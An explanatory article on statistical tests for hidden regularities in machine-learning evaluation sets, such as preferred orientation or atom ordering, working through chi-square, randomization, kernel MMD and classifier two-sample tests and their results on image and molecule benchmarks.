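# Statistical tests for hidden regularities in evaluation sets

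## What does a score on an evaluation set assume about the items in it?

Statistical tests for hidden regularities in evaluation sets are methods for finding patterns in test material that make a machine-learning model's score misleading. An evaluation set is the collection of items, such as photographs, questions or prompts, on which researchers score a model. A benchmark is a published evaluation set with a scoring rule. People usually use the score to support a generalization claim, which is a statement about how the model behaves on items outside the set, such as that it recognizes objects from any angle or refuses harmful requests. A hidden regularity is a pattern in the items that people making such a claim assume is absent and that the set's creators did not report.

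*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) presents the step from a score to a broader claim as a logical inference. The measurement alone describes performance on one dataset, but together with a set of assumptions it implies the conclusion. Many of those assumptions concern how the items came to be in the set, and statistical tests can often check them.

### Forty photographs of mugs

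Suppose a team has built a classifier, a program that assigns labels to images, and scores it on 40 photographs of mugs. The team wants to claim that the classifier recognizes a mug whichever way the handle points. In each photograph, the handle points toward the camera, away from it, left or right. It points right in 22 photographs and in each of the other three directions in six. Could a selection process that favored no direction have produced counts this uneven by chance?

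To find out, a statistician starts by supposing that luck explains everything. This supposition is the null hypothesis. Here it is that each photograph, independently of the rest, had a one-in-four chance of each position, so the expected count is 10 per position. A test statistic then condenses the distance between the data and that expectation into one number. For counts in categories the usual choice is Karl Pearson's chi-square statistic, which Penn State's *Lesson 16*, part of a university statistics course, builds up from the two-category case. For each category, take the observed count minus the expected count, square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

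χ² = (22 − 10)²/10 + 3 × (6 − 10)²/10 = 14.4 + 4.8 = 19.2

Three of the four counts are free to vary, and the total of 40 then settles the fourth, so the statistic has three degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, luck alone takes it to 7.815 or beyond 5% of the time. It reaches 19.2 or more with a probability of about 0.00025, or once in 4,000 tries. That probability is the p-value: the chance of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else in the calculation, were true. (The chi-square curve is an approximation. Penn State's rule of thumb for using it is an expected count of at least 5, which the mugs meet.)

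People who skip the last condition in that definition misread a p-value of 0.00025 as the probability that the handles fell at random. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstandings in every group, from students to statistics teachers. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a p-value measures how badly the data fit all the assumptions at once, so a small one does not show that the null hypothesis in particular is wrong. For example, the photographer may have placed each mug at random but taken about four near-identical photographs of it. The 40 photographs would then show only ten mugs, the statistic should be nearer 19.2/4 = 4.8, and the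 result would not be unusual.

The size of a regularity has to be judged separately from its p-value. In a set of 40,000 photographs, a 26% share of right-facing handles would very probably give a tiny p-value but would hardly matter to anyone. An auditor therefore wants the share itself (55% here, against an expected 25%) as well as the p-value.

In a small set, by contrast, a test can easily miss a real regularity. Power is the probability that a test detects a departure of a given size when it exists. If the photographer's habits gave right-facing handles a 40% share and each other position 20%, a chi-square test with the usual 5% cut-off would detect the imbalance about 42% of the time with 40 photographs and about 84% of the time with 100. So a non-significant result from a small set is weak evidence that the positions are evenly distributed.

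### Five assumptions behind a general claim

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score carries over to new items if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. These conditions support conclusions only about the population the items came from. If the 40 photographs are a random sample of one search engine's mug pictures, the score is a fair estimate of the model's performance on that search engine's mug pictures. The team wanted a conclusion about mugs in any orientation, and that broader claim rests on five assumptions about the items.

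1. Nuisance transformations are evenly represented. A nuisance feature is a property of an item that should not matter to the ability in question, such as the direction of a handle, the length of a question or the template of a prompt. A nuisance transformation changes that feature and leaves the rest alone. When some versions crowd out others, the score is biased. Say the classifier recognizes 90% of mugs with the handle to the right and 50% in each other position. Its expected score on the team's set is 72%, but on evenly turned mugs it would be 60%. A classifier with the opposite weakness would get a score that is too low.

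2. Nuisance features do not predict the label. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a guideline for specifying datasets, gives the example of a cats-and-dogs set in which every cat sits indoors with a food bowl and every dog stands outside against greenery. A bowl detector would score perfectly on it without having learned anything about cats. This failure can survive a perfect balance: half the pictures may have bowls and half not, and the bowl still gives the answer away. The score is again biased, usually upwards, and it measures some ability other than the one in the claim.

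3. Items are independent of one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an unseen larger population, which makes it possible to put an error bar on the score. For a score of 72% on 40 independent items, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/40), about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval reaches some 14 points either way. Now let the 40 photographs be ten mugs with four near-identical frames each. If the classifier gets all the frames of a mug right or all of them wrong, the set holds ten observations and the standard error doubles to 14 points. The score may still be right on average. The error bar is too narrow, and corrections for such clusters of related items exist.

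4. Items are independent of the training data. Contamination is the presence of evaluation items, or close variants of them, in the data from which a model learned. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score overstates how it would do on fresh items. A milder dependence arises without any leaked item, when developers keep choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the same set and the survivors come to suit its quirks. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this kind of reuse does not always invalidate the inference, but that it can call for a much larger set.

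5. Items resemble those met in use. The US standards agency drew a useful line here in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which announces *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy stops at "similar". If the classifier is to work on a café's overhead camera and the photographs came from shopping sites, the score can be unbiased and precise and still describe the wrong population.

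The fifth assumption often fails because of how people gather items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles by Bean and colleagues in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking what was easy to get. The survey advises authors to state the intended population and use before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

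To test for uneven transformations or features that predict the label, an auditor mostly needs the items and their labels. Testing for dependence between items takes some knowledge of their sources, or of how scores vary together. Contamination depends on the particular model, so the auditor needs that model or its training data. Checking whether the items resemble real use requires examples of real use. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that nobody can test directly whether items are independent draws from one distribution. A test can refute a specific consequence of that assumption, such as even handle positions, but passing it leaves every other consequence untested.

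### Tools for testing the assumptions

In most of the tests in this field, an auditor changes the data in a way that should make no difference if an assumption is true, then checks whether it makes one.

Sometimes the harmless change is a reordering. Items are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Two cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, so an ace followed by a king is as likely as a king followed by an ace. They are not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Exchangeability is therefore the weaker requirement, and it is enough for many tests.

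For the mugs, the harmless change is a turn. A group is a set of reversible transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set. Turning a mug on a table by zero, one, two or three quarter-turns gives a group of four transformations, since two quarter-turns followed by three amount to one. An item's orbit is everything those transformations can produce from it, so the orbit of one view of a mug is its four views. The first assumption is that the distribution is symmetric, which Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, describe as all the members of each orbit being equally likely. The opposite extreme is a dataset in a canonical pose, which shows each object in only one orientation.

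A randomization test compares a statistic with the values it takes after random shuffles or transformations that would make no difference under the null hypothesis. For the mugs, an auditor would give each handle a random number of quarter-turns, recompute the chi-square statistic, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic is at least 19.2, so the auditor doesn't need the chi-square curve. Lytsy and colleagues trace the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it for experiments in which the researcher had assigned treatments at random. Nobody assigned the mugs' handle directions at random, so here random assignment is part of the null hypothesis. The auditor must also turn frames from one burst together, or the test will repeat the mistake of counting ten mugs as 40.

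When no single count captures the difference an auditor is worried about, the auditor can use a classifier two-sample test. This trains a classifier to tell two samples apart, and accuracy above chance on items held out from training is evidence that the samples differ. Suppose an auditor has two boxes of mug photographs from different suppliers, trains the classifier on most of the pictures, and holds out 100 from each box. Guessing would sort about 100 of the 200 correctly, so 130 correct would show that the boxes differ, even if nobody can yet say how. A result near 100 is harder to interpret, since the boxes may be alike or the classifier may be too weak to detect the difference. Lawrence and colleagues use the method to test for symmetry by making the second sample a randomly rotated copy of data like the first.

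When there are only 40 items, holding some out leaves few for training. Cross-validation addresses this by rotating the held-out part. The 40 photographs are split into five groups of eight, and a classifier trains on four groups and is tested on the fifth. This repeats until each group has been tested once, so every photograph gets a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. The frames of one burst again belong in the same group, because otherwise the classifier trains on near-copies of its test items.

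### Facts about the world and products of collection

A test that rejects evenness does not show why the items are uneven. Most photographs show mugs standing upright because mugs usually stand that way, so a classifier can reasonably rely on this in most kitchens. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) reports that a Google image search for "mug" returned mugs with almost all their handles facing right. The direction a handle faces in a photograph depends on where the camera is, so this pattern comes from how the pictures were taken and not from mugs themselves. The paper calls this capture bias, because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) also counts lighting, background and camera settings as capture bias, and adds availability bias, which comes from using the most convenient sources.

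Lawrence and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inherent and conventional orientation. The direction of a handwritten 6 is inherent, because half a turn makes it look like a 9, and a model that ignores direction loses information it needs. The direction of a crystal lattice in a data file is a convention chosen by whoever wrote the file. Both produce a strong preferred orientation, and a test for evenness would reject evenness in both cases with an equally small p-value. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the data were produced.

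Whether a regularity matters also depends on the claim the score is meant to support. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* gives the example of food bowls, which are a serious bias if the task is to tell cats from dogs but no bias if the task is to detect animals eating. The same is true of natural regularities. Upright mugs are harmless if the claim is about mugs on tables. If the claim is about a robot that unloads dishwashers, where mugs sit upside down, having only upright mugs in the evaluation set matters as much as the right-facing handles do.

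## How can a statistical test show that data have a preferred orientation or order?

Counting handle positions works for the mugs because there are only four and they are easy to see in a photograph. A molecule in a data file can point in infinitely many directions, and most molecules have no agreed reference direction. A crystal structure written as text lists its atoms in some order, and ten atoms can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. For data like these, statisticians compare the dataset with a randomly transformed copy of itself.

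### Symmetrizing the data

Let p be the distribution of the items and G a group of transformations. The distribution is invariant under G if p(x) = p(gx) for every item x and every transformation g in G, as when mug handles are equally likely to point in any direction. For lists, G contains every reordering, and invariance means that the entries within a list are exchangeable.

Nobody can check that equation separately for millions of reorderings, let alone for every rotation. A single comparison between p and its symmetrized distribution can replace all of those checks. Drawing an item from p and applying a transformation chosen uniformly at random from the group gives a sample from the symmetrized distribution. This distribution is always invariant, because a uniformly random transformation followed by any fixed one is still uniformly random. If p is already invariant, symmetrizing doesn't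 change it. So p is invariant exactly when it equals its symmetrized version. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, build their tests on this fact.

For the 40 mug photographs, symmetrizing changes the shares from 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% to 25% each. The invariance tests below all measure how far the data are from their symmetrized version, and they differ mainly in the distance they use.

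The shortcut requires drawing uniformly at random from the group. This is possible for rotations and reorderings, but not for shifts along an infinite line, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite length.

### The randomization test

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy's version of the randomization test works with any distance between two collections of items. It runs as follows.

1. Choose the distance and a number of redraws B, say 199.
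2. Make a transformed copy of the dataset, with a separate random transformation for each item, and compute the distance between the data and the copy. Call it T.
3. Give every item in the original data a fresh random transformation. This produces an artificial dataset. Compute T for it in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B artificial datasets, and compute

p = (1 + number of redraws with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

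If three of 199 redraws reach the real value, p is 4/200, or 0.02. (In step 2 the user can also pool several copies. In simulations, going beyond two added little power.)

The p-value is exact, which is unusual for a test this general. If the data are invariant, then given an item's orbit, every member of that orbit was equally likely to appear. A fresh random transformation picks from the same orbit with the same probabilities. The real dataset and the 199 artificial ones are therefore 200 draws from one distribution, and the real one is equally likely to take any rank. Its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10/200, exactly 5%. This holds for a dataset of any size and for any choice of distance, though a test with a badly chosen distance may detect little. With B artificial datasets and a cut-off α, the false-alarm rate is α(B + 1) rounded down to a whole number and divided by B + 1, which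 never exceeds α.

The 1 in the formula counts the real dataset among the draws. Without it, the test could return a p-value of zero, which no finite number of redraws can justify.

The proof assumes that the items are independent draws and that no two values of T tie. Ties are common when the statistic can take only a few values, as the chi-square statistic does for 40 mugs. Breaking ties at random makes the test exact again.

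In *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024) trace tests of this kind to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who in 1952 generalized work from the 1930s on reordering. The conventional version applies one random transformation to the whole dataset, while theirs applies a separate one to each item. Applying the same turn to all 40 mugs would never reveal the imbalance, because a shared quarter-turn moves the peak to another position but leaves the chi-square statistic at 19.2.

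A simpler test makes one transformed copy, pools it with the original, and repeatedly resamples two datasets from the pool. This is valid but discards information about which orbit each item came from. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy compared it with the randomization test on simulated clouds of 200 points in four dimensions, each centered 0.4 standard deviations from the center of rotation. The simpler test detected the asymmetry in 87.0% of runs and the randomization test in 98.4%.

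### Measuring distance with a kernel

For the distance, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy mostly use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It rests on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives a similarity score to any two items. A common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two distributions P and Q,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

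where E means the average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within the first distribution, plus that within the second, minus twice the similarity across them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. The name comes from an equivalent definition: among all the functions in a family that the kernel determines, find the one whose mean differs most between P and Q.

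In the mug example, suppose the kernel is 1 when two handles point the same way and 0 otherwise. The MMD² between the observed shares and the even ones is then the sum of squared differences, 0.30² + 3 × 0.10² = 0.12. Multiplying this by the 40 photographs and dividing by the expected share of 0.25 gives 19.2, the same chi-square statistic as before. With this kernel, the MMD test is equivalent to the chi-square test. Other kernels extend it to data that cannot be sorted into four categories.

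The kernel also determines which asymmetries the test can detect. Suppose it is 1 when two mugs are both side-on or both end-on, and 0 otherwise, so it treats left and right the same. If a set has half its handles to the right, none to the left, and a quarter each toward and away from the camera, side-on views make up half the set both before and after symmetrizing, so the distance is zero. Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions. A kernel without that property does not cause false alarms, but the test can miss real asymmetries.

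Even a characteristic kernel can be a poor choice at a given sample size. The Gaussian kernel's bandwidth, σ, sets how close two items must be to count as similar. If σ is very large, all items count as similar, and if it is very small, each item is similar only to itself. Trying several bandwidths and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would make the test inexact. Chiu and colleagues instead choose bandwidths using only quantities that the transformations don't change, such as each point's distance from the center of rotation. These are the same in the real and artificial datasets, so the choice cannot favor the real one. They also compute the MMD at ten bandwidths and combine the results by taking either the maximum or a smoothed maximum.

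The MMD test compares every pair of items, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of items. Approximations are faster but can lose much of the test's power. In one simulation, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy tested whether the order of entries mattered in 200 lists of ten numbers. The full test detected the asymmetry in every run and a fast approximation detected it in 12.2% of runs, but a somewhat slower approximation recovered most of the lost power.

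If the user can define a reference pose for every item, a more direct method is to record the rotation from each item's reference pose to its observed pose and test whether those rotations are uniformly distributed. Reading off handle directions is an example of this method.

### Training a classifier to spot the transformed items

Lawrence and colleagues object that there is often no obvious kernel for the MMD. For materials datasets, a suitable kernel would have to compare three-dimensional arrangements of atoms and take the chemical elements into account. The MMD's units are also hard to interpret, so a value of 0.12 means little to someone who doesn't know the kernel. Lawrence and colleagues use a classifier two-sample test instead.

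One test for a preferred orientation or order trains a small neural network to distinguish unchanged items from transformed ones. The training items are split at random into two halves. One half stays as it is, and each item in the other half gets its own random transformation. A separate set of test items is prepared the same way, and the network's accuracy on them measures the asymmetry. Each item goes into only one half, so the network cannot simply match an item with its own transformed copy.

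For a finite group, the best possible accuracy follows from a short calculation. Take a single orbit with r members. In the original data, member i has probability θᵢ. In the transformed half, every member has probability 1/r. A classifier that sees member i does best to name whichever half produces it more often, so it goes wrong with probability equal to the smaller of the two, weighted by one half because the halves are equally large. Summing over the orbit gives

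best accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

For four rotations with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this is

1 − ½ (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.725

An even distribution gives 0.5, which is guessing. A fully canonical set, with every item in the same one of the four orientations, gives

1 − ½ (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.875

With random quarter-turns, the accuracy of telling untouched items from turned ones can't exceed 0.875. A quarter of the random turns are turns by zero, so the items they apply to, one eighth of the total, look untouched. In general, the maximum accuracy is 1 − 1/(2r) for a group that gives r different views of an item, and 1 for continuous rotations, such as rotations in space. Accuracies for quarter-turns and rotations in space therefore can't be compared without allowing for their different maximums.

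The accuracy depends on how far the whole distribution of orientations is from uniform, so the share of the most common orientation doesn't determine it by itself. A set with half its items in each of two orientations gives an accuracy of 0.75, which is higher than for the set with 70% in one. If the shares observed in the 40 mugs are treated as exact, the accuracy would be 0.65.

The formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect classifier. A real network usually does worse, so apart from sampling noise its accuracy understates the asymmetry. Lawrence and colleagues found that the size of the network made little difference. The type of network can matter a great deal, though, since one built to ignore rotations would score 50% on any dataset. The network can also learn only patterns that carry over from one item to the next, so it would have nothing to learn if each object appeared in a single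 pose but the poses varied unpredictably between objects.

The same method works for order. Another research team had trained a language model on crystals written as text and found that shuffling the atoms made the generated crystals worse, even though the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the files listed atoms in a conventional order. They trained a classifier on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to distinguish shuffled lists from unshuffled ones, and it was 95% accurate.

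### Does the orientation predict the label?

A preferred orientation may or may not reveal the label. In a set of mugs and jugs whose handles all point right, the classifier test gives its maximum value, but handle direction doesn't distinguish mugs from jugs. If the mug handles point right and the jug handles point left, a model can label all the objects without using their shape.

Lawrence and colleagues propose a second measure to separate these cases. It needs a function that takes an item and returns only its orientation. For this they use an equivariant network, meaning one whose output turns along with its input, and they leave it untrained with random weights. A second model then tries to predict the label from that orientation alone, and its error on test items is L. They repeat the exercise after giving every item a random transformation, which destroys whatever the orientation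 could reveal, and call the new error L_rot. The measure is the ratio

t = L_rot / L

If the orientation is no help, the two errors are about equal and t is close to 1. If the model's error is 0.2 on the original items and 0.4 on the randomly turned ones, t is 2. (When the score is an accuracy, where higher is better, the ratio is the other way up.)

One check of the measure used a dataset in which each molecule was turned so that its dipole moment, an arrow describing how electric charge is spread across it, lay along one fixed axis. The task was to predict that arrow, so the orientation revealed its direction, and t rose to about 3.5.

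Lawrence and colleagues designed the measure to help decide whether to train a model on randomly rotated data, which discards orientation information. For an auditor, a high t is a warning that a score may partly reflect pose. There is no established threshold for "high", and a t near 1 shows only that this particular predictor extracted no useful orientation information.

### The search for the worst transformation

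The symmetrized distribution averages over the whole group, which may dilute an asymmetry that only a few transformations expose. An alternative is to find the single transformation that changes the data most. That transformation would also be useful evidence, because an auditor could report, for example, that quarter-turns alter the data drastically, rather than only that the data are asymmetric.

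Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, prove that finding the worst transformation is computationally intractable in general. They construct a finite group, a distance and a simple distribution for which this requires solving a version of the travelling salesman problem. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The result concerns a specially built case, though, and when there are only four rotations, a test can try them all.

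The second result of Soleymani and colleagues makes the search less necessary. Let d(g) be the distance between the distribution of the data and the same distribution transformed by g. They prove that the largest value of d(g) is at most four times its average over random transformations, provided only that transforming two distributions in the same way does not change the distance between them. The average is easy to estimate by sampling, so sampling measures closeness to invariance within a constant factor, however large the group.

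The change under the worst transformation is at most twice the average change, which is a tighter bound than the published factor gives. The worst transformation can be split into two steps, a random transformation followed by whatever transformation is needed to reach the worst one. The second step, considered by itself, is also uniformly random, so the expected change in each step is the average. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the changes in the two steps, so it is at most twice the average. A set with half its handles pointing left and half pointing right reaches this limit. Quarter-turns in either direction change everything, while half-turns and turns by zero change nothing, so if distance runs from 0 to 1, the worst case is 1 and the average is 0.5.

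With the MMD, the test of Chiu and Bloem-Reddy also guards against the worst case. If the kernel's similarity between two items stays the same when both are transformed in the same way, the largest squared MMD over the group lies between 2 and 32 times the squared distance to the symmetrized distribution. A small distance therefore rules out a large asymmetry, at least of the kind the kernel can detect. Sampling transformations does not, however, identify the worst one.

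Soleymani and colleagues also offer a test that needs no random sampling. It uses a generating set, a small collection of transformations that combine to produce the whole group. For example, nine swaps of neighboring entries generate all 3,628,800 orders of a ten-item list, so a distribution unchanged by all nine is invariant under every reordering. But a large asymmetry can split into many small steps. Reversing a ten-item list takes 45 neighboring swaps, each of which may alter the data only slightly. The sample size needed for the test's guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of steps.

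The 2026 paper *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends the approach to other common distances, including total variation and the Wasserstein distance. It also gives explicit sample sizes that limit the risk of missing a worst-case asymmetry.

### Does the label respond to the transformation as claimed?

So far we have asked whether turned items are as common as unturned ones. A claim about robustness also assumes that labels either stay the same when items are turned or turn with them. A photograph of a mug should keep the label "mug" after a quarter-turn, but a label that is a direction, such as the force on an atom, should turn with the item. Statisticians call the first property conditional invariance and the second conditional equivariance. Both can hold in a dataset with a strongly preferred pose.

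The earlier tests don't work here because randomly turning items together with their labels would often produce a rejection just because the items had a preferred pose. In 2023, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy avoided this problem by turning every item back to a reference pose and turning its label by the same amount. If the label responds as claimed, then among items from the same orbit, the realigned label is independent of the item's original pose. Symmetry can therefore be checked with general tests of conditional independence.

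Those general tests have a serious weakness. A 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters shows that a conditional independence test has no power against any alternative if it controls its false-alarm rate for every possible distribution. Chiu and colleagues cite this theorem in their 2024 paper and therefore return to randomization. In one version, the test keeps the realigned labels fixed, draws a new orientation for each item from those seen among items with similar orbits, and turns the label to match. It compares the real labels with many such redraws and computes p with the same formula as before. The p-value is exact if the user knows how orientations are distributed within each orbit. Usually the user has to estimate this distribution from the data, so the guarantee is only approximate, but it improves as the data grow.

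Chiu and colleagues tried symmetry tests on simulated particle collisions, in which one particle's momentum should turn with its partner's. With 100 pairs per run, the tests rejected this symmetry in at most 0.5% of runs. After the researchers shuffled the partners between collisions, the tests rejected it in more than 80%.

If every object appears in only one pose, the test has nothing to compare, however large the dataset is, because each redraw returns the pose the object already had. Such a fully canonical dataset contains no information about how labels respond to rotation, so someone has to collect or produce rotated items first.

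The method can also test a model, using the model's output in place of the label. Chiu and colleagues trained two identical networks to recognize handwritten digits, one on rotated images, and tested during training whether the predicted probabilities were invariant to rotation. After about 30 passes through the training data, the test rejected invariance for the network trained on rotated images about 5% of the time, the test's false-alarm rate. The other network's rejection rate did not clearly settle.

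### What the user has to choose

| Test | Choices besides the group | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization test with MMD (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy) | Kernel and bandwidth | Exact p-value | The distance is hard to interpret |
| Classifier test (Lawrence and colleagues) | Network and training procedure | Accuracy between 0.5 and a known ceiling | A weak network understates the asymmetry |
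| Generating-set test (Soleymani and colleagues) | Kernel, generating set and threshold | A verdict, with a distance for each generator | May need very large samples |
| Conditional randomization test (Chiu and colleagues) | Kernel, effect of the group on labels, and usually a way to estimate orientations | p-value, usually approximate | Cannot work if each object has only one pose |

The randomization test accepts any distance, so it works with a network as well as a kernel. An auditor could use classifier accuracy as T and get an exact p-value for it, but would have to train a new classifier for every redraw. In a large dataset of molecules, almost any asymmetry will be statistically significant, so the accuracy alone is probably more useful than the p-value. A few dozen items are too few to train a classifier on, so a kernel is likely to work better.

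The choice of group matters more than either, because a test can only find asymmetries under the transformations it includes. The set with handles evenly split between left and right passes a test for half-turns but fails one for quarter-turns. A larger group isn't always better. Under all rotations in space, the set would fail simply because the mugs stand upright, and the auditor would learn nothing about the handles. The group should contain only the changes assumed to be harmless in the generalization claim, and all of them.

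Some harmless changes, such as rewording a prompt, do not form a group. Rewording has no exact inverse, and nobody can draw uniformly from all the ways of making a request, so a set of prompts has no symmetrized version to compare it with.

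## What have such tests found in image, shape and molecule benchmarks?

Rotations and reorderings form groups, and many benchmarks for shapes and molecules support claims that assume these transformations are harmless. Lawrence and colleagues ran their classifier test on seven datasets, and it distinguished published items from randomly transformed ones much better than chance on all of them.

| Dataset | Items | Transformation | Accuracy | Maximum |
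|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | About 133,000 small organic molecules | Rotation in space | 98.3% | 100% |
| QM7b | 7,211 even smaller molecules | Rotation in space | 89.7% | 100% |
| ModelNet40 | 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories | Rotation in space | 93.9% | 100% |
| MNIST | Images of handwritten digits | Quarter-turns | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| rMD17 | Simulated motion of single molecules | Rotation in space | 97.9% for aspirin, 79.8% for ethanol | 100% |
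| OC20 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | Rotation in space | 99.3% | 100% |
| Crystal text | Crystals written as lists of atoms | Reordering | 95% | Depends on list length |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for some datasets, such as 97.6% for QM9 and 92.5% for ModelNet40, but differences of a point or two don't matter when guessing gives 50%. The kernel-based test also detected the alignment, though its success depended on the kernel. MNIST has one of the lower accuracies in the table, but it is within a point of the maximum possible for quarter-turns, so nearly all its digits are upright.

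For rotations in space, accuracy would be close to 100% whether a dataset had one preferred pose or two or three, because a random rotation almost never lands on any of them. Lawrence and colleagues therefore trained a second network to work out the rotation applied to randomly rotated QM9 molecules, which is possible only if the molecules started from one recognizable pose. Its error was 13.5 degrees, while a blind guess would miss by about 126 degrees on average, so QM9 seems to come close to having a single pose.

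### Where the poses came from

People write digits upright, so MNIST's alignment reflects how digits look in use. The other alignments come mostly from how researchers prepared the data. Most recent work on ModelNet40 uses a version whose objects are already aligned. The 3D structures in QM9 came from CORINA, a commercial program that converts a written chemical formula into atomic positions. CORINA appears to align molecules by default, but Lawrence and colleagues could not inspect how it does this. They attribute the alignment of QM7b to a preprocessing step that arranged atoms by similarity. For rMD17, they suggest that the starting conditions of each simulation and the shape of each molecule both affect the alignment.

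The OC20 result is nearly inevitable because the catalyst in every file is a flat slab lying in the same plane. A classifier only has to detect whether the slab is tilted. The classifier still reached 96.5% when given only the attached molecules.

A figure in the paper that introduced the crystal text already showed the ordering of atoms, and the test measured it over thousands of crystals. Because the order is conventional, a language model's score on these lists doesn't show that the model would treat a reordered list as the same crystal.

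### What happens to the score when the items turn

Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks on the published items without rotating them, then tested the networks on both original and randomly rotated items. On ModelNet40, one type of network had an accuracy of 78.1% on the original objects and 16.9% on the rotated ones. A second type fell from 84.5% to 7.9%.

On MNIST, a network's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.7% when the digits were given random quarter-turns. The 40.7% overstates its accuracy on turned digits, because about a quarter of the digits stayed upright. If the network got 98.8% of those right, it got only about 21% of the others right. Confusion between 6s and 9s explains little of the drop, since a network trained on turned digits classified 97.6% of them correctly.

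The 78.1% on ModelNet40 is a good estimate of the network's accuracy on new objects of the same kinds, from the same sort of collection and in the same alignment. The test portion contains about 1,230 objects, which gives a margin of error of a little over two points. This estimate may be all a user needs if the objects always arrive upright and facing the same way, but it does not show that the network recognizes chairs or lamps from any angle. The 16.9% also needs careful interpretation because it averages over all rotations, including upside-down ones that would never occur in many applications.

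Alignment can also reverse the ranking of two models. A network of the same type trained with random rotations scored 62.0% on the original, aligned ModelNet40 objects, 16 points lower than the network trained without rotations. On rotated objects, it scored 62.4%, 45 points higher than the other network.

Molecular predictions also got worse when the test molecules were at random angles. For networks trained without rotation, the average error in predicting the size of a QM9 molecule's dipole moment rose from 0.275 to 0.471 debye. Alignment alone can improve a score. When Lawrence and colleagues lined up QM7b molecules by their dipole moments, an ordinary network's error in predicting the dipole fell from 0.100 to 0.037 atomic units. An equivariant network, which cannot benefit from alignment, had an error of 0.041 with or without it.

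### Training with rotations hurts on some aligned datasets and helps on others

The obvious remedy is to rotate the training items. On aligned data, this should lower the score on the original test items, because the network has to learn poses that never occur in those items and loses any information the usual pose provides. Accuracy on the original items fell from 78.1% to 62.0% on ModelNet40, and very slightly on MNIST.

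On QM7b, training with rotations cut the error on the dipole moment from 0.100 to 0.052, even though the test molecules kept their usual alignment. Lawrence and colleagues also tried 12 properties on QM9. The average error fell for six, stayed the same for one and rose for five, but only the increase for zero-point vibrational energy was larger than the variation between training runs. So training with rotations mostly helped or did no clear harm, although QM9 is at least as strongly aligned as ModelNet40.

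One explanation Lawrence and colleagues tested is that orientation helps predict the label on ModelNet40 but not on the molecules. A predictor given only an object's orientation identified its ModelNet40 category correctly 12.5% of the time, against 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for three QM9 properties and 1.03 for the original QM7b dipoles. This fits a result they prove for a simple linear model with more features than training examples. In that model, training with rotations can increase the error if orientation-dependent features are strongly correlated with the features that matter, even when the right answer never depends on orientation.

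The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly limited. It comes from a handful of datasets, and the 3.6 points of accuracy gained from orientation are small compared with a loss of 16 points, though a better predictor might have gained more. Also, when the data are already aligned so that every object has the same pose, the estimated orientations differ only because the shapes do, so the predictor may be using differences in shape. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that an estimated orientation can in principle identify the object.

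A low ratio also doesn't explain why training with rotations helped on the molecules, only why it did no harm. The second possible explanation is that many networks build their predictions from small groups of neighboring atoms, and the same group can point in many directions even when whole molecules are aligned. To check this, Lawrence and colleagues picked three atoms from each QM9 molecule and kept each one with the atoms bonded to it. The classifier correctly distinguished original from rotated fragments only 65.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for whole molecules. Training with rotations may therefore help a network recognize the same fragment wherever it occurs.

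However, ModelNet40 shows the same pattern. In one experiment, the classifier reached 55.6% on patches of 10 neighboring points, 81.5% on patches of 100, and 96.6% on whole objects of 1,024 points. Small parts of ModelNet40 objects are also close to unaligned, yet training with rotations hurt performance on this dataset. Locality therefore can't be the whole difference between the two datasets, and Lawrence and colleagues say they have not established a causal link.

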